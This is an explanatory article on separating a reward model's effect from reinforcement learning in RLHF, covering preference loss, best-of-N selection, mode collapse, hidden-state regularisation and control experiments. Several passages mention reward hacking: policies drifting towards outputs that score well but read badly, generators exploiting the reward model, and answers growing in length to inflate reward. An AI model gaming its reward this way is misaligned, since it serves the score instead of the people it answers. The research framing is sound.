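# What a reward model alone does to a language model's generalisation and diversity, and how to separate it from reinforcement learning

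## What the question asks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two texts is better. Developers still use it, alongside newer methods, to turn a network that continues text into one that answers questions. A second network, the reward model, scores each text by how much people are estimated to like it. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its texts score higher. The question is how the reward model, without reinforcement learning, affects the language model's performance on inputs unlike the training data and the variety of its outputs.

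### The three stages of RLHF

Before RLHF, a base model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by drawing one token after another from its predictions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares a base model with a fine-tuned one on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then went on to state governors, an act on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other fine-tuning, replied with two plain sentences and the dates of Bush's terms.

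Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers collect demonstrations, which are inputs paired with good outputs, and train the base model further to predict those outputs token by token. This changes the model's weights, so it could affect everything the model writes. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to study each stage of the pipeline separately. For one of its two tasks, the demonstrations were about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries.

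Good demonstrations are slow to write, and for qualities such as tone or tact there may be no single right answer to demonstrate. Comparing two drafts is often easier, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. So in the second stage, reward modelling, annotators mark the better of two outputs for the same input, and a separate network learns to predict their choices. This stage does not change the SFT model's weights. Kirk and colleagues had about 64,000 such comparisons of summaries.

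In the RL stage, the SFT model generates outputs for a large set of inputs and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model's weights again to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The score is an imperfect measure of quality, so the model can drift towards texts that score well but read badly. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Training then raises r(x,y) − β·KL, where r(x,y) is the reward model's score for output y on input x, KL measures how far the model has moved from the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05.

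In 2026 this sequence is one part of a longer process. Lambert places it beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking the output, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, rather than from a model of human preferences. This makes recent results harder to interpret, because a model that has gone through "RL" may never have trained against a reward model.

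### How comparisons become a score

To build a reward model, developers copy the language model and replace its last layer. The original layer turns an internal vector, the hidden state, into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The new layer turns the same vector into a single number. In LLaMA 7B, the model that Kirk and colleagues used, the vector has 4,096 entries, so the new layer has only about 4,096 weights, and nearly all of the reward model comes from the language model. Training then usually adjusts the whole network, not just the new layer. Kirk and colleagues started from the base model, but Lambert says developers usually start from the SFT model.

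The training rests on an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that people prefer one output to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. If y⁺ is the preferred output and y⁻ the rejected one, that probability is σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

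loss = −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))

Liu and colleagues use a real pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.3 (these scores are invented). The difference is 1.2, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77 and the loss is about 0.26. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.23 and the loss 1.46. The gradient with respect to the score difference would also be larger in magnitude (0.77 rather than 0.23), so training corrects the score difference most strongly on pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

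This loss depends only on differences between scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.3 give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.3, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores for the same input. The loss also has no term for the probability the copy would assign to either text if it were still generating text, so it doesn't directly reward the copy for keeping or losing its ability to write.

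### Two meanings of "reward modelling alone"

A reward model takes a question and a draft answer and returns a numerical score, but it doesn't write text. Asking what reward modelling alone does to a model's outputs can therefore sound confused, and the question makes sense in only two ways.

One reading of the question is about weights, and asks whether learning to rank texts makes a network a better writer, a worse one or a more monotonous one. The reward model began as a copy of a network that could write, and it would write again if someone restored the old token layer, though perhaps not as before. The experiment is feasible. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) describes a design in which a scoring layer and a writing layer share one network, with an extra text-generation loss to regularise the hidden states. A network that ranks well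 may not write well. *ECHO* (2026) reports that models trained to write directly from preference pairs can collapse as writers while still ranking unseen pairs accurately; across its runs, ranking accuracy was negatively correlated with an external judge's verdict (ρ = −0.78). Those models were generators throughout, so the result is only an analogy for a network with a scoring layer.

The other meaning is selection, which means drawing several outputs from the language model and keeping the one with the highest score. This changes the text the user receives without changing the weights of the generator (the model whose samples are scored). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats changing weights and selecting among samples as separate ways to use the same score. The simplest form of selection, best-of-N, is the main tool for isolating the reward model, because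 it uses the generator and the score but leaves out the RL stage.

Suppose a generator, prompted to name a black cat, outputs Shadow 60% of the time, Midnight 30% and Soot 10%, and a reward model scores Soot highest and Shadow lowest. If we draw four names and keep the highest-scoring one, we get Soot whenever it appears at least once, which happens 34% of the time. We get Midnight 53% of the time, and Shadow only 13%, because it is kept only if all four draws are Shadow. The reward model has changed the output substantially even though the generator was not trained further, but it can't add a name that the generator never produces.

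How good a reward model is depends on whether it is used for selection or for reinforcement learning, so results from selection don't reliably predict results from reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse than a less accurate one when it serves as the target for RLHF.

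### The terms of measurement

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training inputs. For a model trained to summarise Reddit posts, a newspaper article is OOD. Kirk and colleagues tested summarisation models on this shift, from Reddit posts to CNN and Daily Mail articles, and tested instruction-following models on requests that chain several steps together.

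The generalisation gap is performance on familiar inputs minus performance on OOD inputs. If a judge prefers a model's summaries to the reference summaries 60% of the time on Reddit posts and 45% of the time on news, the gap is 15 points. A model that scores 20% on both has no gap but performs poorly. Reward modelling could also improve performance on both kinds of input without changing the gap, so performance and the gap need to be reported together.

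Per-input diversity is how much several outputs for the same input differ from one another. In the cat example, one crude measure is the chance that two answers to the same request differ, which is 54% for the generator by itself. Across-input diversity is how much single outputs for different inputs differ. A model that always writes the same slogan for a given product, but a different one for each product, has no per-input diversity but high across-input diversity. To measure both, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs. They compared the 16 outputs for each input with one another to measure per-input diversity, and compared the first outputs for all the inputs to measure across-input diversity. Terminology varies; *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) calls variety among the candidates for one prompt "beam diversity" and lexical variety over a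 whole set of outputs "dataset diversity".

KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution π and a starting distribution π₀ it is the sum over possible outputs

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

which is zero when the two are identical, and which experimenters average over inputs. For the cat's name, best-of-4 moved the probabilities from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to roughly (0.13, 0.53, 0.34), a KL divergence of about 0.52 nats.

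KL divergence measures how far selection shifts the distribution of answers, but not whether the answers become more or less varied. Best-of-4 with the reward model that favours Soot raises the chance that two answers differ from 54% to 59%, because it makes a rare name more common. If the scores are reversed so that Shadow ranks highest, best-of-4 returns Shadow 97% of the time, and the chance that two answers differ falls to 5%, at a KL divergence of only about 0.41 nats. So with the same generator and the same N, the reward model's scores can determine whether variety rises or nearly vanishes.

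### Why it matters which stage is responsible

People who want a language model to write varied stories, or to give a range of views on a contested question, need to know which part of training to fix. If the reward model causes a loss of variety, the fix is to change the preference data and how the score is built from it. If the RL stage causes it, better preference data will not help much, and the training algorithm needs to change. Researchers have made a serious case for each cause.

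*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of diversity to the preference data. It argues that annotators favour typical text, meaning text that a base model already assigns high probability, even when it is no better. In 6,874 pairs of HelpSteer responses that raters had marked as equally correct, the more probable response tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The weight α on the base model's log-probability was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. A perfect reward model would learn this bias because it is present in the ratings, so in the cat example the reward model itself would rank Shadow highest.

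*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) attributes mode collapse to the objective of the RL stage. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the ratio between two outputs' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. Suppose the starting model gives two outputs equal probability, and their rewards are 1.00 and 0.99. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.001, the better output becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the other. This happens even if the reward and the algorithm have no flaws, because it is the solution the objective specifies. The paper's remedy is to change the training target by raising the reward of good outputs that are improbable under the starting model.

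The two diagnoses overlap. *Verbalized Sampling* derives that typicality bias sharpens the optimum of RLHF by raising the starting model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Here α is the strength of the annotators' bias and β is the strength of the KL penalty, which the people running the training choose, so a weak penalty magnifies any bias in the data. An experiment that compares only the SFT model with the finished RLHF model cannot measure each contribution separately, but adding best-of-N with the same reward model makes this possible, provided that selection and RL apply equal optimisation pressure.

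SFT may also reduce diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, through its training stages. In the version trained on reasoning traces from two teacher models, semantic diversity had fallen by 62% of the base model's level by the end of SFT, and the later RL stage restored 4 points. In the version with broader data, the drop at SFT was 38%, followed by a further 23 points in a stage that trains directly on preference pairs. Neither version has a separate reward model, so these figures don't show whether one would reduce diversity. SFT does not always reduce diversity, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that it can leave a model's output too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data. Any effect of a reward model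 therefore has to be measured relative to the generator whose outputs it scores, which is often not the base model.

Training a reward model does not change the generator's text, because none of the generator's weights change. Its effect on the copied network's own writing is an open question. Using a reward model to select outputs improves them on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. The experiments of Kirk and colleagues support this fairly well for 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks, but the effect on the generalisation gap is less clear. Selection does not appear to make answers to different inputs more alike, though the evidence for this is thinner. Its effect on the variety of answers to a single input depends on which outputs the reward model favours, which those experiments did not measure. The RL stage probably removes more variety than selection does, but it is unsettled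 how much of the difference would remain if the two were compared at equal strength.

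## Does training a reward model change the text the network writes?

In the standard pipeline, training a reward model does not change the text the generator writes, because the two are separate networks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, initialised both from the same weights but trained them separately. The researchers had hoped to use a single network with two output layers, partly because joint training might keep the reward model strong enough that the generator could not exploit it. Several attempts failed because they had at most 60,000 samples for the reward model but 2 million RL episodes for the generator. Training one network to do both tasks well required so many passes over the smaller dataset that the reward model overfitted.

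Later designs share weights between writing and scoring. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes Hydra-RLHF, which saves memory by putting a token layer and a scoring layer on one network. Training both layers together at the supervised stage did not affect performance. During PPO, a version with one set of trainable weights for writing and scoring did worse than a version with two. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies language models used as their own reward models. The score is computed from the probabilities that the model assigns to a text, so training the score necessarily changes the text the model writes. None of these designs isolates reward modelling, because part of the training in each acts directly on token probabilities.

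That leaves the ordinary reward model, whose internal layers once produced text and may have changed during training on comparisons.

### How a scoring layer can disturb the layers beneath it

The scoring layer usually takes the hidden state h at the last token of the answer and returns r = w·h + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. w starts out random because the language model has no scoring layer to copy.

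Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. The gradient of the loss from the previous section, −log p, is −(1 − p)·w with respect to the hidden state of the preferred answer and +(1 − p)·w with respect to that of the rejected one. Each training step therefore pushes the hidden states of preferred answers along w and those of rejected answers in the opposite direction. Early in training, p is about one half, so the push is strong, and its direction is mostly random.

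A small invented example shows how this could change the text. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, h = (2, 1), and the vocabulary has two words, "yes" and "no", whose logits (the scores that become probabilities) are the first and second entries of h. The network would write "yes" with probability σ(2 − 1) ≈ 0.73. Let the random scoring layer be w = (−0.6, 0.8), which gives this state a score of −0.4. If annotators preferred the answer, training pushes h along w, and a push of length 1 moves it to (1.4, 1.8). The score rises to 0.6, which lowers the loss, and the probability of "yes" falls to 0.40. This fall comes from the random starting values of w, since the annotators expressed no opinion about "yes" or "no".

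Real training steps are much smaller, and they change the weights that produce h rather than h itself. But the same weights process every position in every text, so a change that improves the score at the last token could alter predictions anywhere. The updates become less arbitrary once w, which is also being trained, points in a useful direction. The mathematics therefore shows that damage is possible but doesn't tell us how large it is.

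The damage should be worst on unfamiliar inputs. Training shifts the network's hidden states and fits the scoring layer to the shifted states, but the shift is itself fitted to the training inputs. An unfamiliar input's hidden states may shift less, or in another direction, and the scoring layer then scores the input incorrectly.

### The Generalizable Reward Model

The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), the shared-layer design from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keeps the original token layer to counter this problem. Its training loss is

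L = (1 − α)·L_reward + α·L_reg

where L_reward is the usual comparison loss and L_reg is the text-generation loss. Of the three forms that the paper tries for L_reg, the simplest proved the most stable. It raises the probability of the preferred answer y⁺:

L_reg = −log σ(β·log π(y⁺|x))

Here π is the distribution of the retained token layer and β is a scaling constant of 0.1, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty in RL. The regularisation term is not negligible even at the default α of 0.01. If the network gives a whole answer a log-probability of −100, L_reg is about 10 and adds about 0.1 to the total loss, while the comparison loss adds roughly 0.69 at the start of training.

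The paper motivates this loss by assuming an adversarial generator that exploits the reward model, then deriving what the reward model should minimise in response. The derived loss includes text-generation terms for a generator defined entirely by the reward. GRM replaces that generator with an ordinary token layer, which takes less compute to train but is not guaranteed to match it, so the design has to be justified by its results.

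The main experiments used Gemma 2B, a small open model, and measured how often the reward model ranked a pair correctly. The training pairs came from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons. Two other datasets served as OOD tests: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgements on MT-Bench questions. "Frozen" means only the scoring layer was trained.

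| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | HHH-Alignment (OOD) | MT-Bench (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
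| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The regulariser helps more on unfamiliar pairs than on familiar ones. With 400,000 training pairs, it added 1.1 points on Unified-Feedback, the familiar set, and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar one. The most direct sign of distortion is that, with 8,000 pairs, training the whole network raised accuracy on familiar pairs by 3.9 points over the frozen version but lowered it on HHH-Alignment by 3.7. The paper concludes that ordinary training was worse than freezing on unfamiliar data, but the MT-Bench figures, 67.7% and 67.6%, don't support that. With more data, the ordinary model overtook the frozen one on both unfamiliar sets.

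GRM also had a larger scoring layer in this comparison, with 1,024 intermediate units where the ordinary model had a single linear map. The paper also tested a GRM with a linear scoring layer on RewardBench, another set of comparisons, and it still beat the ordinary model. With Mistral 7B and 400,000 pairs, its average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 76.3% for the ordinary model. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, retrained GRM on 40,000 pairs with Gemma 2B and got 73.0% on RewardBench, above the 69.5% that the original paper reports for its linear version. They copied the ordinary model's figure rather than retraining it, so their result is better evidence of GRM's accuracy than of the size of the gain.

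A text-generation loss has also helped reward models that score images. In *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), accuracy on one benchmark of image edits was 0.792 without a language loss and 0.851 with one weighted at 0.7. In GRM, OOD accuracy was best at a weight below 0.1. The two losses use different data and scales, so the weights are not directly comparable.

All of this concerns ranking. The GRM paper offers two explanations for its gains, which are that the text loss preserves useful features and that it stops the reward model from overfitting to spurious ones. Only the first implies that ordinary reward training harms a network's ability to write. Text from GRM's own token layer wouldn't show whether it does, because L_reg trains that layer to produce preferred answers, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning. The paper does show that GRM selects better outputs than an ordinary reward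 model, but a separate language model wrote those outputs. When 7B reward models chose from up to 405 samples per prompt, a stronger reward model, used as the standard of quality, scored GRM's selections at about 1.5 and the ordinary model's at about 0.5.

### Putting the token layer back

A direct test would restore the copy's ability to write and compare it with the network it came from.

1. Choose the starting model and save its token layer. If the reward model starts from an SFT model, that SFT model is the reference, not the base model.
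2. Train the reward model on comparisons alone, with no text-generation loss, and save copies along the way.
3. Remove the scoring layer from each saved copy and attach the original token layer, with no further training. The copy from step zero must reproduce the starting model exactly. Some models use one matrix both to read tokens in and to write them out, and for these the experimenter must also decide whether to restore the input side.
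4. Measure perplexity on held-out text, both similar to the preference data and unrelated to it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a value of 8 means that the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.
5. Let the restored network and the starting model answer the same inputs with the same sampling settings, and compare task accuracy, per-input diversity and across-input diversity.

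Diversity scores are informative only alongside a measure of quality, or when the experimenter computes them on outputs that pass a quality check. If reward training scrambles the hidden states, the restored network may write sixteen different nonsensical outputs for one input and score as very diverse. If training instead pushes many states in the same direction, the network may repeat one phrase.

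Control experiments can show where any change comes from. If only the scoring layer is trained, the restored network must write exactly as before, and any difference means there is an error in the procedure. Freezing only the lower layers shows how deep the change goes. Low-rank training (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix and learns a small correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, the correction has about 1.6% as many trainable numbers as the matrix. If full training damages the network's writing but low-rank training does not, the damage depends on how freely the weights can change. Most of the GRM experiments used rank 32, so their ordinary reward models may understate the effect of full training.

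Two further controls distinguish explanations that perplexity alone cannot. The first is a reward model trained on the same pairs with the preference labels shuffled. If the text it writes with the original token layer restored has changed just as much, the scoring layer and the extra training caused the change, not the annotators' preferences. The second is a new token layer trained on top of the frozen reward model. If the model writes badly with the original layer but well with the new one, reward training has rearranged the information needed for writing without destroying it.

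No published study appears to run this test. The closest is a side experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who put a generation layer and a scoring layer on one network and blocked the generation loss from changing the layers beneath. The generation layer therefore had to learn to write from hidden states it could not influence, much like the control with a new token layer. But they used the layer to supply token probabilities for training the reward model, and did not report how well it wrote. They reported the reward model's accuracy, which was 74.7% on RewardBench with 40,000 pairs, against 75.8% when a separate generator supplied the probabilities.

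One interpretability method applies a language model's token layer to the hidden states at each depth to see which word the network is heading towards. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, applies the scoring vector w instead, to see where the score builds up. Applying the original token layer to the same states would give a first look at what the reward model could still write. Compute is not much of an obstacle. The GRM experiments needed about 30 GPU-hours to train a 2-billion-parameter reward model on 40,000 pairs, and about 94 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

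### Models trained to judge in words

Work from 2026 provides indirect evidence. Some researchers trained a language model to judge answers and then checked whether it also wrote better ones. These judges keep their token layer and write out a verdict, often after some reasoning, instead of returning a number from a scoring layer.

In *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models to rank computer programs. For each programming problem, a model wrote 64 candidate programs, which the experimenters ran against tests. They then formed groups of four with at least one correct and one incorrect program, and the model had to write a ranking of each group. Its reward was the share of correct–incorrect pairs it put in the right order. The training algorithm was GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and makes those with above-average reward more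 probable. No part of the reward depended on writing a correct program, but the share of problems that Qwen3-30B-Thinking solved with a single attempt rose from 65.4% to 68.5%.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model by supervised learning on rankings from a larger teacher model. Its ranking quality improved from 70.1 to 73.6 on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list, and its single-attempt score was 65.4%. The paper concludes that supervised training improved judgement without improving generation, and that RL transfers the benefit to generation.

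That conclusion requires measuring the programs that the supervised model itself writes, and it is unclear whether the paper does this. It attributes the supervised judge's gain in best-of-4 accuracy to better selection from "the unchanged base generator", which suggests that the judge only ranked programs by the original model. The supervised model's single-attempt score also matches the original's to the decimal, and its results are almost identical to those of a judge trained by RL that ranks the untrained model's programs. Both score 65.4% for single attempts and 70.4% for best-of-4, with NDCG of 73.6 and 73.7. A fresh measurement would be unlikely to agree so exactly, since the paper's two figures for the same untrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking generator differ (45.8% and 47.0%). The generator was therefore probably unchanged by design, in which case the experiment doesn't show how supervised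 judge training affects the programs a model writes.

*JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model first to judge solutions to mathematics problems and then to solve the problems. To judge a solution, the model wrote a critique followed by a verdict of correct or incorrect. The full method averaged 79.8% on mathematics, against 76.1% for ordinary RL on the same problems, and its answers were 42% shorter.

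The more useful result here comes from the version that stopped training after learning to judge. It was worse at mathematics than the full method but better than the SFT model it started from, scoring 75.9% against 74.0% on mathematics and 77.8% against 74.5% on tests in other fields, including an improvement from 80.6% to 85.9% at following explicit instructions. Average output length hardly changed on mathematics, though it fell by about a quarter on one competition set and rose by a tenth on an easier one. In this case, learning to judge did change what the network wrote, including on tasks unlike its training data. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports a similar transfer. Models trained only to check their own answers solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, with much shorter reasoning, while training on solving did not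 improve checking.

Duo and colleagues also report a change of style. The starting model's perplexity on sampled outputs rose during judge training but stayed flat under ordinary RL. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy scores, because the paper does not specify whether the samples were solutions or critiques, and critiques would have high perplexity under the starting model even if the solutions had not changed. Neither study measured how much answers to the same problem differ, so neither shows whether diversity changed.

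### Why judge training by RL is a different experiment

In both studies the improved judges learned by reinforcement learning. It is tempting to treat them as reward models that turned out to write well, but the training acts on the network differently. For a reward model, one training step moves the weights in the direction

(1 − p)·[∇r(x,y⁺) − ∇r(x,y⁻)]

which contains two scores and no token probabilities. The network writes nothing during training. For a judge trained by RL, the step is roughly

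A·∇log π(o|x,C)

where C is the set of candidate answers, o is the judgement that the network has just written about them, and A is how far the reward for o exceeds the average for other judgements of the same candidates. This makes well-rewarded text more probable and poorly rewarded text less probable, as the RL stage of RLHF does. It trains the network as a writer, even though the subject of the writing is other answers. An improvement in the network's own solutions could come from learning to judge or from RL on its own reasoning, and the second is what an experiment on reward modelling alone has to exclude. The labels differ as well, since both studies rewarded agreement with a test or a known answer and not with human preferences.

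In one comparison, Jiao and colleagues used RL both times and changed only the task. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's single-attempt score rose from 65.4% to 67.1% after RL on writing programs, and to 68.3% when the RL was on ranking programs instead. Most of the improvement appeared without any judging task. The benchmark has 131 problems, and the remaining 1.2 points are as large as the gap between the two figures for the untrained 4-billion-parameter generator.

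## Choosing the systems to compare

Training a judge by RL mixes the effect of learning to judge with the effect of RL, so it can't isolate the reward model's contribution. Best-of-N selection involves no RL, but an improvement from it is still hard to interpret on its own. The improvement might come from the annotators' preferences, a tendency to pick long answers, or a fault in the sampling code. To distinguish these causes, an experimenter needs several systems built from the same generator and several ways of scoring its outputs.

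### Five systems from one generator

| System | How it produces an answer | Change to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | Draws one output | None |
| Best-of-N | Draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward | None |
| Tilted distribution | Draws one output from the generator's distribution, reweighted by the exponential of the reward | None |
| Copy trained on best-of-N outputs | Draws one output | Supervised learning |
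| RL-trained model | Draws one output | RL against the same reward model |

The difference between best-of-N and the generator alone shows what the reward model adds when it can only choose among outputs that already exist.

The tilted distribution is the optimum of the KL-penalised RL objective. If an RL-trained model behaves differently at the same penalty strength, its training did not reach that optimum. If the two behave alike, the objective explains the behaviour, rather than the algorithm. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, approximated this distribution for the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B by repeatedly rewriting part of an answer and using the reward to accept or reject the change. Their main comparison did not include an RL-trained model. It used best-of-N and a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate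 reward model. They also combined many samples into one final answer, usually by majority vote. This helps accuracy, but an experiment on diversity would have to report single draws.

Training a copy of the model on best-of-N outputs changes its weights without RL. *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls this procedure rejection sampling and distinguishes it from best-of-N, although Kirk and colleagues use the two names for the same thing. If best-of-N keeps the generator's variety but the copy loses it, supervised training on selected text would be enough to cause the loss without RL. A second copy, trained on the same number of randomly chosen outputs, would show how much the model changes from further training alone.

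### Splitting the effect of RLHF in two

With three of these systems, an experimenter can divide the total effect of the RL stage into two parts:

(RL − generator) = (selection − generator) + (RL − selection)

Each term is the difference between two systems' scores on the same measure. The example below shows why the middle system matters, using invented win rates (%) against fixed reference answers.

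| System | Familiar inputs | OOD inputs | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Best-of-N | 55 | 42 | 13 |
| RL-trained model | 50 | 45 | 5 |

On OOD inputs, the RL-trained model scores 15 points higher than the generator, and best-of-N selection accounts for 12 of those points. The generalisation gap falls by 5 points overall, but selection widens it by 3 and the step from selection to RL narrows it by 8. Without the best-of-N results, readers would see only that RLHF narrowed the gap, and they might attribute this to the reward model.

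The equation holds for any numbers, because the selection term cancels. But its two parts measure the contributions of the reward model and of RL only if all three systems share the generator, the test inputs and the sampling settings, and selection and RL use the same reward model at the same strength. The measure must also allow subtraction, as win rates against a fixed opponent do. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) uses the starting model as that opponent, so the generator's win rate is 50% by definition. Head-to-head win rates between the systems don't add up in this way. If selection beats the generator 60% of the time and RL beats selection 55% of the time, RL could still beat the generator at many different rates.

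Even then, the two methods use the reward model differently. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so applying any increasing function to them, such as doubling, leaves its choices unchanged. RL also responds to the size of the differences between scores, which is why a reward model that ranks perfectly, as in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, can still be a poor target for RL. The first term therefore measures only what the reward model's ranking contributes.

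Best-of-N and RL also use the reward model at different times. In best-of-N, the reward model scores candidate responses to each new input. An RL-trained model answers without the reward model, using what it learned from the training inputs. On OOD inputs, best-of-N selection therefore depends on how well the reward model generalises, while the RL-trained model's performance depends on how well the language model generalises.

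The judge has to be independent of both methods. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, with a version of it trained by RL with an object detector as the reward. For each of 398 prompts, a vision-language model picked the best of 16 images from the original generator, and this image was compared with a single image from the RL version. People judged the RL version correct more often, by 5.5 percentage points. On the same images, the gap was almost twice as large with an automatic judge similar to the RL reward, and zero with one similar to the vision-language model. Each automatic judge was more lenient towards the method that had used a similar scorer.

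That experiment compares two practical options, but its main result doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the reward used to train the RL version was not used to pick outputs for the other. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used the same reward models to select the best of up to 256 outputs from small SFT models and to train those models by RL. They measured quality with two separate reward models and a set of language-model judges.

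### Controls for the scorer

Keeping one of the N outputs at random should give the same average result as the generator alone. If it doesn't, some other step, such as a filter for empty answers, is affecting the results. Comparing a scorer with random selection also shows whether the scorer makes the results worse. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), one scorer learned from pairs in which a person wrote the preferred image caption and a model wrote the rejected one. When it chose among 16 model-written captions, its choices scored worse for hallucination than random ones in all four test conditions (0.422 against 0.370 in the first). The scorer had learned to recognise human authors, which didn't help it choose among captions that were all written by a model.

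A length-only scorer keeps the longest output, or the shortest if annotators tended to prefer short ones. If it reproduces most of the gain from best-of-N, the reward model may be measuring little more than length. In RL, Wang and colleagues looked at the part of the reward gain that their independent reward models did not confirm. They estimated that 14% to 30% of it was associated with length, depending on the models. In the case with the highest share, answers had grown from 218 to 847 tokens. Their estimate is correlational because it relies on differences in length between repeated training runs, whereas a length-only scorer would test the effect directly. Most diversity measures also change with length.

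A reward model with shuffled labels is trained on the same texts as the real one, but its labels no longer reflect the annotators' judgement. It still gives each text a consistent score, so its selections aren't random and may happen to favour formal or repetitive texts. These arbitrary preferences will vary with the shuffle, so the experimenter should train several models on different shuffles and average their results. The difference between that average and the real reward model's result is the part of the effect that depends on what annotators preferred.

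The RL-trained model needs a similar control. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) ran 100 steps of RL on mathematics problems several times, changing only the reward. Accuracy on the MATH500 test was 72.2% before training, 72.8% after training with a random reward, 76.8% with the paper's own judge as the reward, and 76.9% with a reward based on the correct answers. The 0.6-point rise from the random reward was within sampling noise, so nearly all of the improvement depended on information in the reward. A reward model trained on shuffled labels would be a stricter control than random noise, because RL can steer a model towards a consistent preference even if it is meaningless.

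A perfect picker always finds the best of the N outputs, which sets an upper limit on what any reward model could achieve by selection. Bhatnagar used one to tell whether failures came from bad choices or from a lack of good candidates. Averaged over all prompts, the perfect picker needed about eight images to match one image from the RL version, while a vision-language model used as the picker still fell short with 32. So the generator often produced a correct image that the vision-language model did not pick.

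Results varied by type of prompt, which the average doesn't show. About a fifth of the prompts specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. A person looking through eight images from the original generator found a correct one for 52% of these prompts, whereas a single image from the RL version was correct for 92%. A better picker could not close that gap at eight samples, though a larger N might close some of it. The RL version solved 20 prompts that the original generator had failed in 128 attempts, and the original generator solved half of those when given 1,024 attempts.

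Summaries and stories have no single correct answer, so the judge has to act as the perfect picker by keeping the output it rates highest. A second judge should then score that output. If the same noisy judge picked and scored the outputs, it would tend to pick ones it had overrated, making the upper limit look too high.

### Crossing the training data

When best-of-N does worse on unfamiliar inputs, either the generator produced worse candidates or the reward model selected badly among them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda, considered unfamiliar inputs a more severe problem for the reward model than for the agent, because further training can sometimes repair the agent if the reward model still works.

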